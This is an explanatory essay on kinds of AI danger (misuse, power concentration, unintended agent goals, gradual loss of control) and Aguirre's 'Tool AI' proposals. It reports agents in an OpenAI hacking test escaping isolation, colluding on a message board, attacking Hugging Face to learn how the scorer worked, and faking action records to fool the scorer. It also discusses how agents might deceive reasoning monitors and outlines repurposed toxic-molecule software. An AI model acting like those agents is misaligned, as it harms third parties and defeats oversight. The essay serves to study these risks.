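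Surveys of workers are a weaker guide. Wilkins's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work* describes a poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which 20% of full-time American workers said AI had taken over some of their tasks and 15% said they had taken on new tasks because of AI. Neither figure measures how much more anyone produced, and workers can lose tasks without losing their jobs.

National statistics might not show the effect of narrow AI at first. Suppose an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its output in five years because of narrow AI. Total output would rise by only about 2%, or 0.4% a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. The industry's own figures would show the doubling clearly.

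## Which dangers follow from tools and which from agents

Someone who wants to cause harm can do enormous damage with a program that has no goals, and an agent can cause harm that nobody wanted. People could also lose control of a society full of useful AI even if every system does what it was built to do. Sorting these dangers by where the goal comes from is useful because protection against one often does little against the others.

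| Danger | What the AI has to do | Who supplies the goal | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Answer a harmful request well | The user | Limits on access; checks on orders for dangerous materials |
| Seizure of power | Do work that used to need many willing people | The owner | Limits on what any one owner controls |
| Unintended goals | Choose and carry out actions | Nobody on purpose; the goal comes out of training and the task | Better training, monitoring and containment |
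| Gradual loss of control | Take over work and decisions, one by one | Nobody in particular | People who can still judge the results and switch the system off |

A system can pose any of these dangers without being built like a brain or having human motives. All of them get worse as a system becomes competent at more things, but even a very narrow system can be misused.

### Misuse of a tool

It isn't easy for someone who wants a chemical weapon to find chemists and convince them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A capable tool would supply the skill without anyone having to be persuaded. Karnofsky and Tallinn had the same worry about a planner used by someone with bad intentions.

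The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses software to look for new drugs. A Swiss arms control conference invited the company to talk about misuse, which its researchers said they had never thought about. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how they took a program that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward them instead. The program generated 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and new ones that it predicted would be even more toxic.

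Nobody made any of these molecules, so the exercise did not show that they were as toxic as the program predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* puts the computing time at under six hours and concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such a program. The tool needed no information about war, and it worked as well with the new scoring rule as with the old one.

Fabio Urbina and his co-authors published the result in 2022. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. A list of new poisons adds little danger if the hard part of an attack is making a poison and using it. Urbina and his co-authors pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order with few checks, which partly answers the objection. But that is a weakness in the chemical trade, and fixing it would help against old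 poisons too.

Similar concerns now apply to biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* finds significant risks in current models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, instead of human language. A model that helps design a treatment for a virus may also help somebody make a virus more dangerous. These models also increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* argues that AI could reduce the training an attacker needs, so a small group might attempt what once took a state or a specialised institute.

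How serious this danger is depends on how much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in design. An attacker with a good design would still have to grow the virus or purify the protein, and might fail. This practical work would be less of an obstacle if AI also helped with it, by diagnosing failed experiments or running laboratory robots.

### Power for whoever owns the system

Rulers depend on other people, who can refuse to help. A government that wants to read everyone's letters needs thousands of clerks, some of whom will object or warn the public. Narrow software with no goals of its own can read the letters instead, and the government then needs only a few technicians.

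Companies could gain power in a similar way. Aguirre fears that much of the economy could move into AI systems run by a handful of companies, and that these companies might then take over governments or fall under their control. He is mainly concerned with superhuman AI, but he thinks concentrated power would remain a problem even if nobody built it.

Competition is the strongest reason to doubt this. If several companies and countries have similar tools, none of them gains much over the others. The danger is therefore greatest if one project gets far ahead, which Yudkowsky expected and Hanson did not. It is also greater inside a country, where citizens rarely have tools as good as their government's, although the government still needs people to make arrests.

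Giving everyone the same models would reduce any single owner's power, but it would make misuse easier, because anyone who can download a model's parameters can usually remove its safeguards. Aguirre instead proposes that governments or non-profits develop some AI for the public, and that governments buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to citizens. These measures would spread money more reliably than control, because receiving a dividend gives a citizen no say in what the model does.

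### Unintended goals: the Hugging Face incident

An agent can harm people who never dealt with it, because it chooses its own way to a result. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. An agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

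The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

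Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the flags. But they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The scorer OpenAI used did not check how the agents got the flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

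Fortune (2026) quoted Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation found that agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. Some refused. One stopped because it had no permission to interfere with Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

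Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so they could run experiments for the others. This is closer to the unselfish machine Yudkowsky described than to the robot rebels of science fiction. Their unselfishness made the agents more dangerous because they could try things that an agent concerned only with its own score would have avoided.

All this could be seen as the result of a badly run test, since OpenAI gave impossible tasks to an unusually persistent model and left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But companies run so many agents that some could still misbehave after a reduction that large. If 5% of agents misbehaved without the safeguards and 0.05% with them, ten agents in a run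 of 20,000 would still misbehave.

The incident also doesn't show that the agents had a lasting desire for power. They sought passwords and access because these might help them pass a test. Drexler had argued that a small goal with a deadline gives a program no reason to gather resources, but some of these agents had days to work on their goals.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to go through most of the records. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's review found that this kind of rule-breaking had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of it.

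### Losing control without a culprit

Suppose a city council uses a program to rank applications for housing. The program makes fewer mistakes than the staff, so the staff stop reading the applications, and the council stops hiring people who could. Ten years later, nobody at the council can tell whether the ranking is still fair, and switching the program off would leave thousands of people waiting. The council has lost control of its housing policy, even though the program only ranked applications.

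Aguirre describes social media feeds that use AI to choose whatever will hold each person's attention, because the companies that run them compete for it. These are narrow systems, and nobody built them to change how people argue about politics. He thinks society's failure to control them "does not bode well" for AI assistants, which may come to handle much of what people do online. But feeds are better evidence of unplanned influence than of lost control, since people can stop using them and governments can regulate them.

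AI's effect on work may matter more than its effect on attention. Aguirre cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over some parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it has taken over too many. People whose work nobody needs can't gain much by going on strike, and a government that doesn't depend on their taxes has less reason to listen to them. Alignment wouldn't prevent this. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a forum post, argues that even superhuman agents that did what people intended would damage human autonomy by making people obsolete.

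People have long depended on machines without losing control of them. A modern city can't function without electricity, but its residents can still vote for a government that regulates the power companies. This is good evidence that dependence isn't dangerous in itself. The housing program is different because it replaces the judgement the council would need to overrule it. The council could protect itself fairly cheaply by having trained staff decide a random sample of applications and compare their decisions with the program's. It's less clear that the council would keep paying for this, especially if the program were usually right.

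### Different safeguards for tools and agents

Making a tool perfectly obedient does not prevent misuse, because attackers also want it to obey. The main safeguards for tools therefore limit who can use them and what people can do with the results. After the toxic-molecule exercise, Urbina and his co-authors suggested letting outsiders use such models through an online service, with the code and data available only on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting people who appeared to be developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

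Another possibility is to check designs when somebody tries to make them. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024) reports that the researchers David Baker and George Church proposed storing the DNA sequences behind artificial proteins for use in screening. Such screening could work even when nobody knows which program produced a design. The programs themselves may be hard to control, since some need little computing power. *Sequence-Based Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction and Its Applications in Drug Discovery* warns that individuals with enough knowledge could run one kind of protein model for harmful purposes.

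With agents, developers also have to influence what the system chooses to do and notice when it chooses badly. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It now uses AI to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models during tests and training that involve tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

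OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what the agents had done. The security team would also have had to act on the alert. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the message board and the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several such signs.

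Agents might also learn to deceive a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, where agents had made one command look like another. All the cases were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, which is what OpenAI's monitors read. If later models learned to disguise it too, this monitoring would be much less useful.

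Many current models need both kinds of safeguard, because a general model can help a person plan an attack, or carry one out while trying to do something else. Developers decide how strong the safeguards should be partly by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. OpenAI's highest level for hacking ability is "Critical", and in August 2026 the company said that its Astra models might have capabilities at that level.

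None of these thresholds depends on whether a model resembles a human mind. A narrow model with no ability to act could be dangerous enough to need the strictest controls, while a friendly, very humanlike chatbot might need hardly any. But ability alone doesn't determine how a model will behave. In OpenAI's repeated test, changing the instructions and the software around a model made it far less likely to attack other systems, although the model was no less capable. Thresholds for single models are also a poor defence against gradual loss of control, which could come from thousands of individually harmless systems.

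### The proposal to build only tools

Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI without that combination. His "Tool AI" includes agents, such as self-driving cars, that lack at least one of the three properties or that people can reliably control.

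His detailed rules are less absolute than his slogan of closing the "gates" to AGI:

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
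| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Only systems in the last row face an outright ban, which would last until governments agreed to raise the limits. One limit is 10²⁷ operations for training, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The other limit, 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system, is meant to stop an AI from thinking too fast for people to supervise.

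Aguirre would also change the law on damages. A developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could be personally liable in the worst cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could stay under the ordinary rules. He thinks legislators could do this much sooner than set up a new regulator, and that it would give companies an immediate reason to prefer tools.

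Passive systems are hard to identify, and Aguirre admits that a very general and capable one may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. His definition of autonomy therefore includes any system that somebody could easily adapt for long tasks. This closes the loophole but makes the rule much broader. It would probably cover the leading models of late 2026 even if they were sold only as chatbots, so governments would have to restrict existing products as well as future ones.

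#### Enforcement

Aguirre argues that a ban on certain programs could be enforced, even though software is easy to copy and hide, because the most powerful AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could design the chips to stop working without regular permission from a regulator.

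An inspector's computer could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip could answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply came back within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel both ways.

These methods become less useful as AI gets more efficient. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a system that needed ten times the legal limit today would fit within it in about two and a half years. He accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the limit, or eventually replace it with rules based on what systems can do. The limit would delay such systems, and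 its value would depend on what people did in the meantime.

The computation limit would do almost nothing about narrow tools. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, millions of times less than the limit. He suggests stricter rules for especially dangerous narrow systems, such as one expert in virology, but a regulator couldn't find them by counting chips. Regulators would still have to rely mostly on access limits and screening.

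#### Competition

A company that stopped building agents would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that stopped might fall behind its enemies. Aguirre agrees that no company or country can easily stop alone. He wants governments to restrain the companies, and he wants the United States and China to agree on limits, with an international agency to check compliance. The United States would begin with a pause that it could lift if other countries refused to follow.

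Aguirre also argues that winning the race to build AGI would be worthless. An uncontrollable AGI would take power from whoever built it, so the United States and China are competing "to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". If both governments believed they would lose control, each would have a reason to stop regardless of what the other did, just as armies have not tried to create cloned soldiers. But a government that thought it could control an AGI would see a rival's restraint as an opportunity. The argument therefore depends on persuading governments that AGI would be uncontrollable, which AI researchers still dispute. Aguirre acknowledges that countries have a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

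Aguirre accepts that some cures would arrive later if scientists had only tools, and he considers this a real drawback. He replies that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This argument is persuasive if the chance of disaster is substantial and tools can supply most of the benefits in the meantime, but it is less persuasive to someone with a fatal disease, who may not live long enough to benefit from safer AGI.
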